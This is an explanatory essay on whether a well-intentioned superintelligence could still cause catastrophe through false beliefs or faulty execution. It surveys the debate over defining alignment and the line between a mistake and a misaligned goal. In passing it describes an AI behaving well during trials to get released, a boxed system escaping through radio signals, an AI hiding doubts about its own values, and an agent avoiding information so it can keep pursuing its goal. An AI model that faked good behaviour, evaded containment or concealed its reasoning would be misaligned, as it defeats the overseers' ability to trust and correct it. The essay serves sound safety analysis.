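# Could a Friendly Superintelligence Still Cause a Catastrophe by Accident?

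## The question and the argument behind it

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was skilled only at chess. It also excludes the scientific community, which achieves more than any one researcher but is too loosely connected to count as a single intellect. The definition does not require a superintelligence to know everything, so it could forecast better than any human and still be wrong.

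The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence acts as its makers intend, even though it may have aims of its own. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), leading AI companies and academic researchers see work on this problem, which they usually call alignment, as a main route to safe AI. Suppose the work succeeds, and the first superintelligence is trying to do what its makers want. Would that remove the risk of catastrophe? Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of civilisation, up to human extinction, that is hard or impossible to reverse.

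An obvious reason for doubt is that an agent with good aims can be wrong about the world, about people or about itself. If it acts on the error, that mistake may accidentally cause harm that it did not foresee or did not recognise as harm. Writers on the subject have given this possibility much less space than hostile or indifferent machines, but they have noticed it. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, for instance, lists four "catastrophic error modes", the first of which is a superintelligence that is "by no means infallible".

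### The control problem

The standard account of the control problem, in a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), starts from the principal–agent problem in economics. This problem arises when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act in its interest. John Danaher's commentary on the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of a buyer who has no time to look at houses and hires someone to view them and negotiate. The agent wants the fee and will never live in the house, and the buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent viewed. So the agent has a reason to cut corners and a good chance of not being caught.

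Bostrom finds two problems of this kind in any project to build a superintelligence. The first is between the sponsor and the developers, and ordinary management can deal with it through background checks on key staff, version control for the software and several independent auditors. The second, which he calls the control problem, is between the developers and the AI itself. It arises mainly once the system is in operation, and he thinks it needs new techniques.

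Bostrom argues that the familiar technique of testing a system, watching it behave well, and releasing it gradually fails for an agent capable of strategic planning, because such an agent could behave well during the trials in order to be released. The technique works for most technologies because their performance in early trials is a fair guide to their performance later. Developers also have to put some method of control in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may hold what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody could then impose control on it.

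He sorts the candidate methods into capability control, which limits what the superintelligence can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Under capability control, its makers might box it, cutting it off from the world except through a few restricted channels. They might arrange its surroundings so that it has reason to cooperate. They might also stunt it with slow hardware or little data, or set tripwires that shut the project down at the first sign of a breach.

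Bostrom illustrates the difference with a billionaire who sets up a charitable foundation. When she writes its purpose into the articles of incorporation and picks a sympathetic board, she is selecting its motives. If that fails and people who don't care about her cause take over, legal authorities can still fine or close the foundation, and this threat keeps its behavior roughly acceptable. The threat is a form of capability control, and it depends on the authorities being more powerful than the foundation.

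Capability control also makes a system less useful to its owners, and a perfectly isolated system would do nothing for them. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading-group guide to the book, adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without offering a safe way to use one at full capacity, though it allows that this may be too pessimistic. Anyone who wants the full benefits of a superintelligence therefore has a strong reason to try shaping its motivation. Bostrom's 2003 paper had already argued that the best way to make a superintelligence beneficial is to give it philanthropic values, with friendliness as its top goal.

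### Friendly AI

The word "friendly" in that paper comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the same theory, defines a Friendly AI more loosely as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity. Both definitions concern conduct, and Yudkowsky was explicit that the term did not imply any particular internal design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. In his view, an AI's internal workings matter because they produce the external results.

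Yudkowsky illustrated this definition with an imaginary planet where the side of the road people drive on is a violent political issue. The Dexters want everyone on the right and the Sinisters want everyone on the left. Both parties ultimately want fewer traffic accidents and disagree only about which side produces fewer, which can be tested. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller, he wrote, sends the cars to whichever side actually minimises accidents. A controller that wanted fewer accidents but was wrong about which side produces fewer would therefore not be taking the perfectly Friendly action.

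If "Friendly" keeps this meaning, the question about accidents has a useless answer, because an AI that wiped out humanity by mistake would by definition not have been Friendly. Bostrom's use of the word is more helpful here. He calls an AI friendly if its aims are good for people, whatever comes of its actions. He also argued that such an aim would last. Someone who truly cares about you wants to go on caring about you, and an agent with a friendly top goal would see that dropping it makes the goal less likely to be achieved. But he claimed only that the agent can be relied on "not to deliberately rid itself of its friendliness", which leaves open how well its plans will turn out.

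### A devoted helper with a false belief

Danaher's house-hunter does damage because he wants the fee more than he wants a good house. Suppose instead that the buyer's sister does the searching. She has surveyed houses for twenty years and wants only to see her brother's family well settled. She finds a sound house at a fair price. According to the seller's papers, the boiler is new, so she tells the family they can run it all winter. The papers are genuine, but they describe the boiler next door. In the first cold week, carbon monoxide from the old boiler kills the family.

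Better motives would not have saved them, because hers were already what anyone would want. Paying her more, watching her for signs of disloyalty or choosing a more loving sister would not have corrected her false belief. A second look at the serial number or an alarm on the landing would have helped.

### The argument in five premises

Replace the sister with a superintelligence and the house with a civilisation, and the worry becomes an argument.

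1. Solving the control problem fixes what a superintelligence tries to do.
2. Harm can come from false belief or faulty execution as well as from aims.
3. A superintelligence will still make some serious mistakes.
4. Some of these mistakes would be catastrophic before anyone could correct them.
5. Neither good aims nor known safeguards would rule out every action that carries such a risk.

Therefore some risk of catastrophe remains after the control problem is solved.

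In premise 1, solving the control problem has the narrow sense of giving the system the right aims, which AI researchers call intent alignment. Bostrom's statement of the problem can be read more broadly, since he asks how a sponsor can get a superintelligence that "would realize the sponsor's goals", and realizing a goal means achieving it. The premise also concerns motivation selection rather than limits on capability. Limits such as a box restrain a mistaken agent as much as a hostile one, so whatever protection they provide belongs under premise 5, with the safeguards.

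The idea in premise 2 is as old as the term Friendly AI. Yudkowsky called it a "non-malicious mistake" when an AI fails to achieve its own top goals even though those goals have not been corrupted or misread. He likened such mistakes to putting on your shoes before your socks. The causes he listed include not looking far enough ahead, understanding too little to predict side effects, and simple factual error. Observers who see only the harm may find it hard to tell whether the AI made a mistake of this kind or had corrupted or misread goals.

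Faulty execution is a little different, since the agent may believe nothing false about its goal and still do something it never decided to do. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wipes one particular bit throughout its own memory through a million small decisions, each clearing one small block and none large enough to set off a check. The AI never chose the overall result, and would have caught the error if it had considered the act as a whole. Yudkowsky did not expect this fault to survive in any AI able to harm a human, but thought designers should plan for it anyway.

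Premise 3 moves the argument from agents in general to superintelligence in particular. It can be true even if a superintelligence would make far fewer mistakes than people do, as long as the number of serious ones does not fall to zero. Those mistakes may also differ from human ones. Bostrom suggested that artificial minds might easily guard against some human errors and biases but be more prone to others "that not even the most hapless human would make".

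Premise 4 is that correction would come too late for some mistakes, so it concerns timing as well as the size of the mistake. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom *Superintelligence 13* quotes at length, expects machines to make even big mistakes but is untroubled, because humans make them too and "we keep correcting them." But a friendly agent might welcome correction and still finish acting before anyone, itself included, saw what was wrong. The premise rests on how powerful Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect the first superintelligence to be. Bostrom thought it might be able to bring about almost any possible outcome, and Yudkowsky advised designers to plan as if the first version had to be free of unrecoverable errors.

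Premise 5 rules out the replies that an agent with good aims would decline to do anything so dangerous and that its makers would have put enough safeguards around it. The word "known" restricts the claim to safeguards that people can already describe. Bostrom illustrates the idea with an example about boxing. A computer without robot arms or a network connection might still affect things outside its box by moving electrons around its circuits in patterns that produce radio signals. A metal mesh would block the signals, but the builder still wouldn't know how many other holes there are.

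Accident is a different risk from deliberate misuse of an aligned system, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat as a catastrophic danger in its own right, and from harm caused by competition among many actors. Those risks could also remain after the control problem is solved. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) holds that the fundamental danger lies in the power that superintelligence confers and in the lower barriers to building dangerous technologies, and was never a loss of control.

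### Two conclusions

The claim that solving the control problem would not remove the risk of catastrophe can mean two things, because "remove" can mean reducing a risk to zero or making it too small to affect what anyone should do. The weak conclusion is that some chance of a catastrophic accident would remain, however small. The strong conclusion is that the remaining risk would be large enough to affect what people should do.

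A little arithmetic shows how far apart they are. Take one consequential decision by a friendly superintelligence. Let *m* be the chance that the decision rests on a serious mistake, *c* the chance that a mistake of that sort would be catastrophic if nothing stopped it, and *u* the chance that neither correction nor safeguard stops it in time. The risk from that decision is

*r* = *m* × *c* × *u*.

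The weak conclusion follows if all three factors are above zero. The strong conclusion depends on how large they are and on how many such decisions are made. Over *n* independent decisions, each with the same risk *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. If *r* is one in a million, that chance is about 0.1% over a thousand decisions and about 63% over a million. These figures are invented, and real decisions would not be independent if the same false belief lay behind many of them. Two people could accept all five premises and agree on the risk of a single decision, but disagree completely about whether to worry because they expect different numbers of decisions.

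In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) accepts that AI research raises the risk of extinction from an unfriendly superintelligence from zero to low, but he denies that the risk is large enough to worry about. He compares it to the risk of a morning jog, which makes a heart attack or stroke more likely for the next half hour or so but can still be sensible because the benefits of exercise outweigh the danger. The same reasoning would apply to accidents caused by a friendly superintelligence. Bostrom points to another benefit of building one, which is that it could help reduce other threats to humanity's survival that we would otherwise still face, such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology.

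Yudkowsky argued that planners should weigh stakes as well as probabilities. He compared an AI that runs a city's traffic, with a few million lives in its care, to one powerful enough to affect billions of people and the whole human future. By strict arithmetic, he reckoned, a 0.1% chance of the powerful AI deserves as much weight in planning as the certainty of the traffic controller, though he did not claim to follow strict arithmetic himself. He wrote that a *perfect* Friendly AI "creates zero risk", but his standard for one that people might really build was that it be less likely to go wrong than a human mind that copied itself into a computer and raised itself to superintelligence.

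## Whether "aligned" already means "makes no catastrophic mistakes"

According to Premise 1, solving the control problem fixes what a superintelligence tries to do. A critic can reject the argument here by saying that an AI that kills everyone by mistake was never aligned, so its makers hadn't solved the control problem. Whether the critic is right depends on what "aligned" means. Some researchers use the word for an AI with the right motives, and others for an AI that actually benefits people.

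### Trying to do what the operator wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the standard narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compared such an AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants, and he would consider the alignment problem solved if people built one. He later settled on the name "intent alignment."

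The definition covers the assistant's motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. An assistant who knew everything about H would be better at the job, being less likely to get H's wishes wrong, but would not be more aligned. Christiano allowed that if an assistant can't recognise H or communicate with H, it may make no sense to ask whether the two are aligned.

Christiano listed several ways an aligned assistant can go wrong. It might misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what H wants at that moment. It might know too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect, or see the side effect but know too little about H to realise that it is bad. It might also build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

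Christiano's example of a simple mistake is about fruit. A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim "A is trying to do what H wants". On the *de re* reading (Latin for "about the thing"), the claim means that A is trying to get the particular thing H wants, which is oranges. A is buying apples, so the claim is false. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), it means that A is aiming at whatever fits the description "what H wants". A is buying apples because it thinks they fit, so the claim is true. Christiano's definition uses the *de dicto* reading, and he calls A aligned.

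The same holds when the stakes are much higher. A superintelligence might release a new crop to end a famine, unaware that the pollen will destroy every other crop. It would be aligned *de dicto*, because it is trying to do what people want, but misaligned *de re*, because nobody wants what it is doing.

Christiano accepted this consequence. The post grew out of a discussion with Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk. Christiano told him that an AI could, technically, kill everyone by mistake while trying to do what people wanted. He thought that any sensible definition of alignment would have to allow this. An AI that secretly plotted to kill everyone would not count as aligned, because it would be hiding a plan it knew people didn't want.

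A note at the end of the post bears directly on premise 1. Christiano had earlier called his subject "AI control", following Bostrom, and he switched to "alignment" after other people expressed concern about the older term. He saw the two as slightly different, with the control problem being how to cope with the possibility that an AI has different preferences from its operator, and alignment being one approach to it, which is to avoid that difference altogether. A secure box therefore addresses the control problem without being a form of alignment. Neither term, as he uses it, covers an AI that shares its operator's preferences and acts on a false belief.

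### Broader definitions

Other writers define the problem more broadly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, counts harmful side effects as part of the control problem. By this definition, if an AI reached its goal but poisoned a river on the way, the control problem would still be unsolved, even if the AI didn't know about the river.

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, named the outcome impact alignment. Whatever its motives, an agent is impact-aligned if it doesn't take actions that people would judge to be bad or catastrophic. A hostile AI could be impact-aligned if it were sealed in a box and couldn't do anything to anyone. The sister who told her brother's family to run the old boiler was devoted but not impact-aligned.

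The broadest definition comes from Arbital, an online encyclopaedia. It uses "AI alignment" for the whole research topic of how to develop advanced machine intelligence so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. Dai, who thought Yudkowsky had probably written the page, pointed out that this definition even includes estimates of how fast an AI might become more capable.

Arbital also defines "total alignment", which sounds stricter. An advanced agent is totally aligned when it can assess the exact value of any well-described outcome, and hence the exact subjective value of its actions and plans. This requires very thorough knowledge of values, but the agent can still be wrong about facts. It could know exactly how bad it would be for a family to die of carbon monoxide poisoning and still mistakenly believe that their boiler was new.

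The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely associated with Yudkowsky, had used "aligned" in 2014 for a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano and Dai disagreed about what this meant. Christiano took it to be practically equivalent to his own definition, because doing what H wants is a beneficial goal, and an AI can pursue it while adopting a harmful subgoal out of a false belief. He didn't think anyone could be asking for an AI with no harmful subgoals, since that would require nearly perfect knowledge of the world. Dai emphasised "reliably". He thought most people would say that an assistant who correctly works out that H wants oranges is pursuing beneficial goals more reliably than one who buys apples instead.

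| Definition | What it requires | Would a well-meant catastrophe mean that the problem had not been solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment (Christiano) | The AI is trying to do what its operator wants | No |
| Control problem (as Christiano describes it) | People can cope with an AI whose preferences may differ from theirs | No |
| Control problem (Future of Life Institute) | As above, and no harmful side effects | Yes, if the harm was a side effect |
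| "AI alignment" (Arbital) | Running the AI produces good outcomes | Yes |
| "Total alignment" (Arbital) | The AI can assess the exact value of outcomes | Only if the mistake was about values |
| "Aligned" (MIRI, 2014) | The AI reliably pursues beneficial goals | Disputed: it depends on "reliably" |
| Impact alignment (Hubinger) | The AI takes no actions that people would judge catastrophic | Yes |

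Writers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. *Reframing misaligned AGI's* applies the word "misaligned" to an assistant who is genuinely trying their hardest to serve your values and asks for help when things are unclear, which is close to Christiano's picture of an aligned one. For Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, success depends on whether people can use the agents as well as on the agents' motives. His conditions in *What is it to solve the alignment problem* include becoming able to get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from some of the superintelligent agents. Agents with good motives wouldn't meet that condition if they made so many mistakes that nobody dared to use them.

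### What the broad definitions do to the question

If "aligned" is defined in a way such as Arbital's or Hubinger's, solving the alignment problem removes the risk of accidents by definition, as it did with Yudkowsky's definition of "Friendly". That answer is useless because it doesn't explain how to solve the problem, and the definition makes the problem much larger.

Christiano used an example from physics to show how much the Arbital definition enlarges alignment. Suppose some high-energy experiment could set off a catastrophe that present theories don't predict. Under the Arbital definition, AI alignment includes working out the relevant physics and making sure the AI knows it, as well as nearly all other research on risks to human survival. Christiano asked Dai whether the broad definition was also meant to include making an AI better at predicting the world. Dai said he thought so,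 at least when a wrong prediction could lead to an existential catastrophe. Christiano regarded any definition that fails to separate alignment from capability as a non-starter.

Dai also tried defining an AI as X% aligned if, in the limit of infinite computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value that is physically possible. Such an AI could work through every possible theory of physics for itself, so the definition wouldn't depend on human progress in physics. But Christiano replied that infinite computing power would also remove most of the difficulties that people want to call alignment. The definition also wouldn't cover what happens when the AI runs on a real computer with an imperfect model of its users.

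More generally, he argued that people will almost certainly never build an AI that knows every relevant fact about the world and about human preferences, so "aligned", "safe" and "Friendly" can't mean never making a morally relevant mistake. The words must mean something milder, such as striking a reasonable balance between the risk of catastrophe and what is lost by doing nothing. He added that nobody had yet offered a convincing version of this milder standard, and that there may be no sharp line between success and failure.

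The narrow definition, which concerns only motives, implies that some risk remains almost as automatically as the broad one implies that none does, because no motive guarantees true beliefs. So premise 1 is safe on Christiano's definition, but it supports only the weak conclusion, because no definition can settle how often a well-motivated superintelligence would go badly wrong.

The main danger is switching between definitions partway through a discussion. Dai worried that a reader who had learned the word "alignment" from MIRI would misunderstand someone who said they were optimistic about solving it. The reader would take this as optimism about getting good outcomes, when the speaker may have meant only that AIs will be trying to help. Dai thought confusion over such a central term could lead to serious policy errors. He suggested "AI motivation" for the narrow problem and "AI alignment"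 for the broad one. Christiano preferred to keep "alignment" for the narrow problem and use "beneficial AI" for the broad one. He noted that MIRI's own writers, whatever their official definition, mostly talked about alignment as pointing an AI in the right direction.

### Motivation and competence

In a comment on *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also made a practical case for keeping motives separate from competence. The older approach divided the work into definition and optimization. Researchers would first define the behavior they want, typically as a utility function, which scores every outcome by how good it is. They would then work out how to build a system that gets a high score. Shah read Christiano as proposing to divide the work into motivation and competence instead. Researchers would first build an AI that is trying to do what people want, and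 then make it competent enough to do it. Google DeepMind later drew a similar line by listing mistakes as a source of risk separate from misalignment.

Shah put motivation first because he thought it contained the major, urgent difficulty. He wrote that an AI that tries to do what people want could certainly make mistakes but seems much less likely to cause something like human extinction, though he granted that it still could.

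He also expected safety to degrade more gradually under this division. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimises hard for it, so even a slightly wrong definition in a utility function can lead to very bad results. A slightly faulty motive might do less damage, because an AI that is roughly trying to help may also accept correction, and correction would bring its motive closer to the right one.

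Another of his reasons was that people can already have the right motivation. Shah could easily imagine a human who was really trying to help him, but not one who could work out the optimal behavior for his goals, let alone carry it out.

He acknowledged the new division's drawbacks. It is informal, whereas the old one can draw on the mathematics of expected utility, and in 2018 researchers had done little work using the new one. He also expected many researchers to argue that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave as if it were maximising a utility function, in which case the old problems would return.

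Shah's claim that incompetence "probably leads to small problems, not big ones" matters a great deal for the strong conclusion because it concerns the size of the remaining risk. He offered it as a judgement, without a model or data. The comparison with human helpers only partly supports it. A well-meaning human assistant does limited damage partly because they have limited power, which would not be true of a superintelligence.

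When Dai pressed him, Shah gave a more specific reason for optimism, which was that a well-motivated AI would probably realise it should help people understand their own values and take no irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai agreed that the realisation would be easy but thought that acting on it would be hard, because deciding what counts as high-impact already requires some idea of what matters. An AI that was only slightly unsure about values could avoid any action that some plausible set of values would count as irreversible, but if it were very unsure, this would rule out almost everything. Dai gave the example of negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. If it is true, perhaps he should be spending all his resources on stopping the technology that leads to space colonisation, and anything else he does is an irreversible loss.

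### The dispute over priorities

Dai agreed with most of Shah's points for and against the new division. His main objection was that it moved problems he considered urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", with the suggestion that they could wait. The two he named were helping people understand their values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He also feared that an AI with good motives might corrupt human values by accident.

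Christiano had given grounds for this objection in his post, where he wrote that he preferred the narrow definition partly because the broader one included many subproblems he thought much less urgent. In reply to Dai, he withdrew the remark, saying it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research. He didn't think it was obvious that alignment mattered more than the problems Dai had named, but he still wanted a separate word for it so that people could discuss the problems one at a time and disagree about which mattered most.

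He based his own ranking on rough numbers. He put the chance that AI would be "solidly superhuman" within 20 subjective years at more than a third, and guessed that in those cases alignment failures would destroy about 20% of the total value of the future. Multiplying these and spreading the result over 20 years gives a loss of about 0.3% a year. He thought work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective. He called the reasoning entirely quantitative and said he knew of no simple argument against Dai's priorities. These were quick guesses from 2018, and someone who changed either factor could reasonably reach a different ranking.

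Shah came to suspect that he had been discussing how to get AIs to do what people want, while Dai had been discussing how to make the future go well. That difference explains part of their disagreement, but not Dai's further objection that motivation and competence can't be cleanly separated.

Suppose, he said, that researchers build a perfect imitation of a human who wants to help H. To make it more competent, they give it a superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, which makes the oracle optimise for something harmful, and the world ends. Shah first called this a clear failure of competence, because the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the world's destruction. Dai pointed out that once the oracle was pursuing its harmful goal, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what H wanted. Shah then said that the combined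 system had no single motivation, but that if he had to choose, he would call it a failure of motivation. Christiano answered that the combination is not aligned in situations where the human would ask such questions.

This matters for premise 1. If an AI can be aligned in some situations and not in others, and an honest mistake can move it from a situation where it is aligned to one where it isn't, then "solving the control problem" has to mean something like keeping its motives right in every situation it will meet, and competence would be part of that.

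*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* describes the reverse problem, in which training an AI to have good motives damages its thinking. An AI might learn to be highly certain that it should align with humans, and so suppress any philosophical reasoning that raised doubts about this. Or it might profess uncertainty about ethics but avoid applying it to its own values, which would distort its reasoning about AI values in general. It might even realise that its certainty was unjustified and hide this. If training has these effects, researchers could not simply give an AI good motives first and add philosophical competence later.

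Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, made the sharpest attack on the split in a later review on the same page. She argued that intent alignment is too ill-defined and, to the extent that it is well defined, too weak to deal with the urgent core of the problem. An agent whose goal is defined as whatever the user truly wants counts as intent-aligned, even if its starting beliefs about what that is could be anything. Any harm it does then counts as an innocent mistake. Kosoy said such an agent "can be anything at all" unless its designers build in some specific assumptions about what users want.

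She also described how a systematic error, rather than bad luck, might lead a well-meaning AI into a catastrophe. The AI comes to believe that it is probably in a simulation run by a malicious superintelligence. The simulated user would approve of a certain irreversible action, so the AI expects approval and goes ahead. But the AI is in the real world, where the action is a disaster for the user. The AI's devotion to the user doesn't prevent this, because the flaw is in how it forms beliefs.

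Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but said he would find it quite surprising, especially if designers were specifically training AIs to accept correction. He saw no argument that it was likely, let alone more likely than an AI pursuing the wrong goal. He also agreed that much depended on assumptions about starting beliefs, but said the same was true of Kosoy's own approach. She wanted to start from explicit assumptions about reality and prove a limit on how far a learning system could fall short of the best it could have done.

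He used an analogy to defend working on motivation first. In it, you have to say whether a fair coin, tossed 21 times out of your sight, lands heads more often than tails. Machine A is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each toss. Machine B is perfect, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. Machine A gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Trying to build machine B gives the right answer about 75% of the time, if you guess whenever it isn't ready. An imperfect solution that people can actually build may therefore be the better plan.

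Kosoy replied that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is grave and solving it might take longer than the time available. Shah had imagined her saying that intent alignment might reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 3%, while her approach would reduce it to 1%. He chose those figures only for illustration, but a remaining risk of 3% would be more than enough to support the strong conclusion.

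## Telling a mistake from a misaligned goal

Kosoy complained that under a loose enough definition of alignment, any harm an AI does can pass for an innocent mistake. The opposite error is to treat every harmful mistake as a sign that the AI had the wrong goal. On that view, Premise 2 fails, because an AI with the right goals could not cause harm through false belief or faulty execution alone.

A mistake and a misaligned goal can cause power cuts that look the same to the people affected. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, gives an example of a mistake. An AI agent running a power grid isn't aware that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, causing a power cut. *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes an AI with a misaligned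 goal. Its designers want it to supply electricity to two towns, but because of a problem with its objectives, it supplies only town A during certain storms.

One way to tell a mistake from a misaligned goal is to imagine correcting the agent's beliefs. DeepMind's agent would ease the load if someone told it about the weak line. Carlsmith's agent would carry on even if it were told that town B had no power, because its objectives give town B no weight in a storm.

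The difference also affects how dangerous the agent will be in future. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an online essay, gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone might be unable to aim, or it might have learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore them, and the child was wearing one. The drone that can't aim is much safer, because it kills people only by coincidence. Better aim would also fix it, but would make the drone that targets people in hats more dangerous.

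### What an agent can get wrong

An agent can be wrong about the world, as DeepMind's agent is about the transmission line. This can happen even when an agent reasons well. Shah and colleagues point out that medical staff often pass on key information by talking to each other. An AI that sees only the digital records could read them all correctly and still make a poor decision about a patient.

A friendly AI can also be wrong about people, like Christiano's apple-buying assistant. Shah and colleagues mention an AI system that mistook a sarcastic comment for serious advice and suggested adding glue to a pizza to make the cheese stick.

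An agent may also misjudge its own reliability. Suppose a medical AI recalls a drug dose and is so sure of it that it doesn't look it up. The dose is wrong, but the AI's more basic error is to trust its memory that much. This is a failure of calibration, which is the match between how confident an agent is and how often it is right. Overconfidence makes other errors more dangerous because the agent sees no reason to check or ask.

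Lastly, an agent can have a sound plan and carry it out badly. Shah and colleagues worry about AI systems that break a large problem into many nested smaller ones. The part that solves a small problem may not have access to the whole project's priorities, and the part that combines the answers may misuse them without information on how they were reached. Shah and colleagues compare this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where upper management didn't take low-level concerns seriously enough.

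One accident can involve several of these errors. The sister in the boiler story was wrong about the world, and arguably also about how far she could rely on papers she hadn't checked.

### Whether the AI knew

Shah and colleagues sort the risks from AI into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
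- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm through a short sequence of outputs, without knowing that they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no change to a single person or system would have prevented it.

They accept that the areas overlap and don't cover everything. They leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely.

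The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what it means for an AI to know something, and Shah and colleagues define knowing very broadly. In their fuller definition, an AI's behavior is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, and that must therefore be present in the AI or its training process. A factor counts if researchers could detect it by training a probe, a small program that reads information from the model's internal activity, even if the AI can't put it into words. Shah and colleagues compare this to a person's unconscious biases.

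An AI can cause harm for an extrinsic reason, meaning one that lies in its surroundings. For example, an AI might make a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI. The harm depends on a fact the AI didn't have, so the joke is a mistake.

Under this definition, a false belief can count as either a mistake or misalignment, depending on where it came from. Suppose the grid agent had the maintenance records all along, but training had taught it to skip them because reading them slowed it down. It still wouldn't know about the weak line in the everyday sense, but the reason for the power cut would now lie in the agent and its training, so Shah and colleagues would call the agent misaligned.

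The definition doesn't sort every case neatly. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to "a lack of capabilities or information", but a missing capability, unlike missing information, is a fact about the AI itself. They count the glue on the pizza as a mistake, although one could argue that the fault lay in the model's inability to recognise sarcasm.

Even so, one of their examples is enough to support premise 2. An AI designs a new chemical compound that turns out to be destructive in a way the AI did not know about. They compare it to ice-nine, a fictional material in a 1963 novel by Kurt Vonnegut. Their principle for ruling out misalignment is informed oversight, which requires overseers to know everything the AI knows and to judge its outputs correctly in that light. They acknowledge that this wouldn't prevent the disaster, because the cause of the harm lies in the environment. So some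 harmful mistakes would remain even if developers solved misalignment in this very broad sense.

### Whether the objectives were at fault

Carlsmith instead defines misaligned behavior as unintended behavior that arises because of problems with an AI's objectives. Suppose a designer wants an AI to make money on the stock market, and the AI loses money because it was wrong about whether a stock would rise. Its behavior is unintended but not misaligned, since it was trying to make money as the designer wanted.

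He writes that misaligned behavior is typically "unintended but still competent". He compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation, and to a heat-seeking missile chasing the wrong target rather than a nuclear plant melting down.

Carlsmith distinguishes a mistake from a misaligned goal even when the mistake is fatal. In one example, Bob, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, builds Fred, who wants the same. In some situations, Fred's attempts to make paperclips will reduce the number of paperclips or kill Bob. Carlsmith still calls Fred fully aligned with Bob, as long as Fred keeps trying to make paperclips. He adds that one can always construct a situation in which a system makes a mistake or falls for a deception, with catastrophic results.

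The word "because" in Carlsmith's definition means that classifying a harm depends on what caused it. Some philosophers instead define misalignment as a property of an agent's goals, whatever the agent does. Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that on such a definition, an AI would be misaligned if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. If that AI burned out a transmission line it believed to be sound, it would have a misaligned goal and would also have made a mistake, but the goal wouldn't explain the power cut.

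Telling a mistake from a misaligned goal can be difficult because an AI's behavior depends on both its objectives and its beliefs. Carlsmith credits Christiano with the point that, given the AI's false beliefs in the stock-market example, its owner would be better off if it were trying to *lose* money. In that sense, the AI is trying to do something its owner doesn't want. Calling it aligned relies on a common-sense idea of which objectives and abilities its designers had in mind. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to decide when objectives are to blame. He suggests that, if necessary, people could stop talking about alignment and instead discuss unintended or catastrophic behavior, whatever its source.

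### Two kinds of side effect

A side effect is a change an agent causes that isn't part of its goal. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues made a broken vase the standard example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for research on accidents in machine learning. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If its objective depends only on where the box ends up, the robot has no reason to go around the vase and will knock it over if that is quicker.

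Another robot might have an objective that includes keeping the vase safe, but still break the vase because its camera can't see it. Telling this robot where the vase is would prevent the damage, but the same information wouldn't change what the robot with the incomplete objective does. Amodei and colleagues used "accident" for any unintended harm that results from poor design, which includes the harm done by the robot that ignores the vase. If "accident" means only harm that results from a mistake, then only the robot that couldn't see the vase causes an accident.

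The phrase "harmful side effect" can apply whether or not anything was wrong with the agent's goal. The difference between a mistake and a misaligned goal also matters for prevention, because a penalty for side effects in a robot's objective can discourage only the changes that the robot predicts.

### Hard cases

Suppose the grid agent could open the maintenance file but has learned not to, because the file often contains reasons to cut the power and the agent wants to keep it on. The agent really doesn't know about the weak line, but its ignorance lets it keep the power on. Shah and colleagues would look for the cause of that ignorance inside the agent and call the agent misaligned. Carlsmith would need to know why the agent leaves the file closed. Its objectives are at fault if it values uninterrupted power above everything else, but not if it never thought to check.

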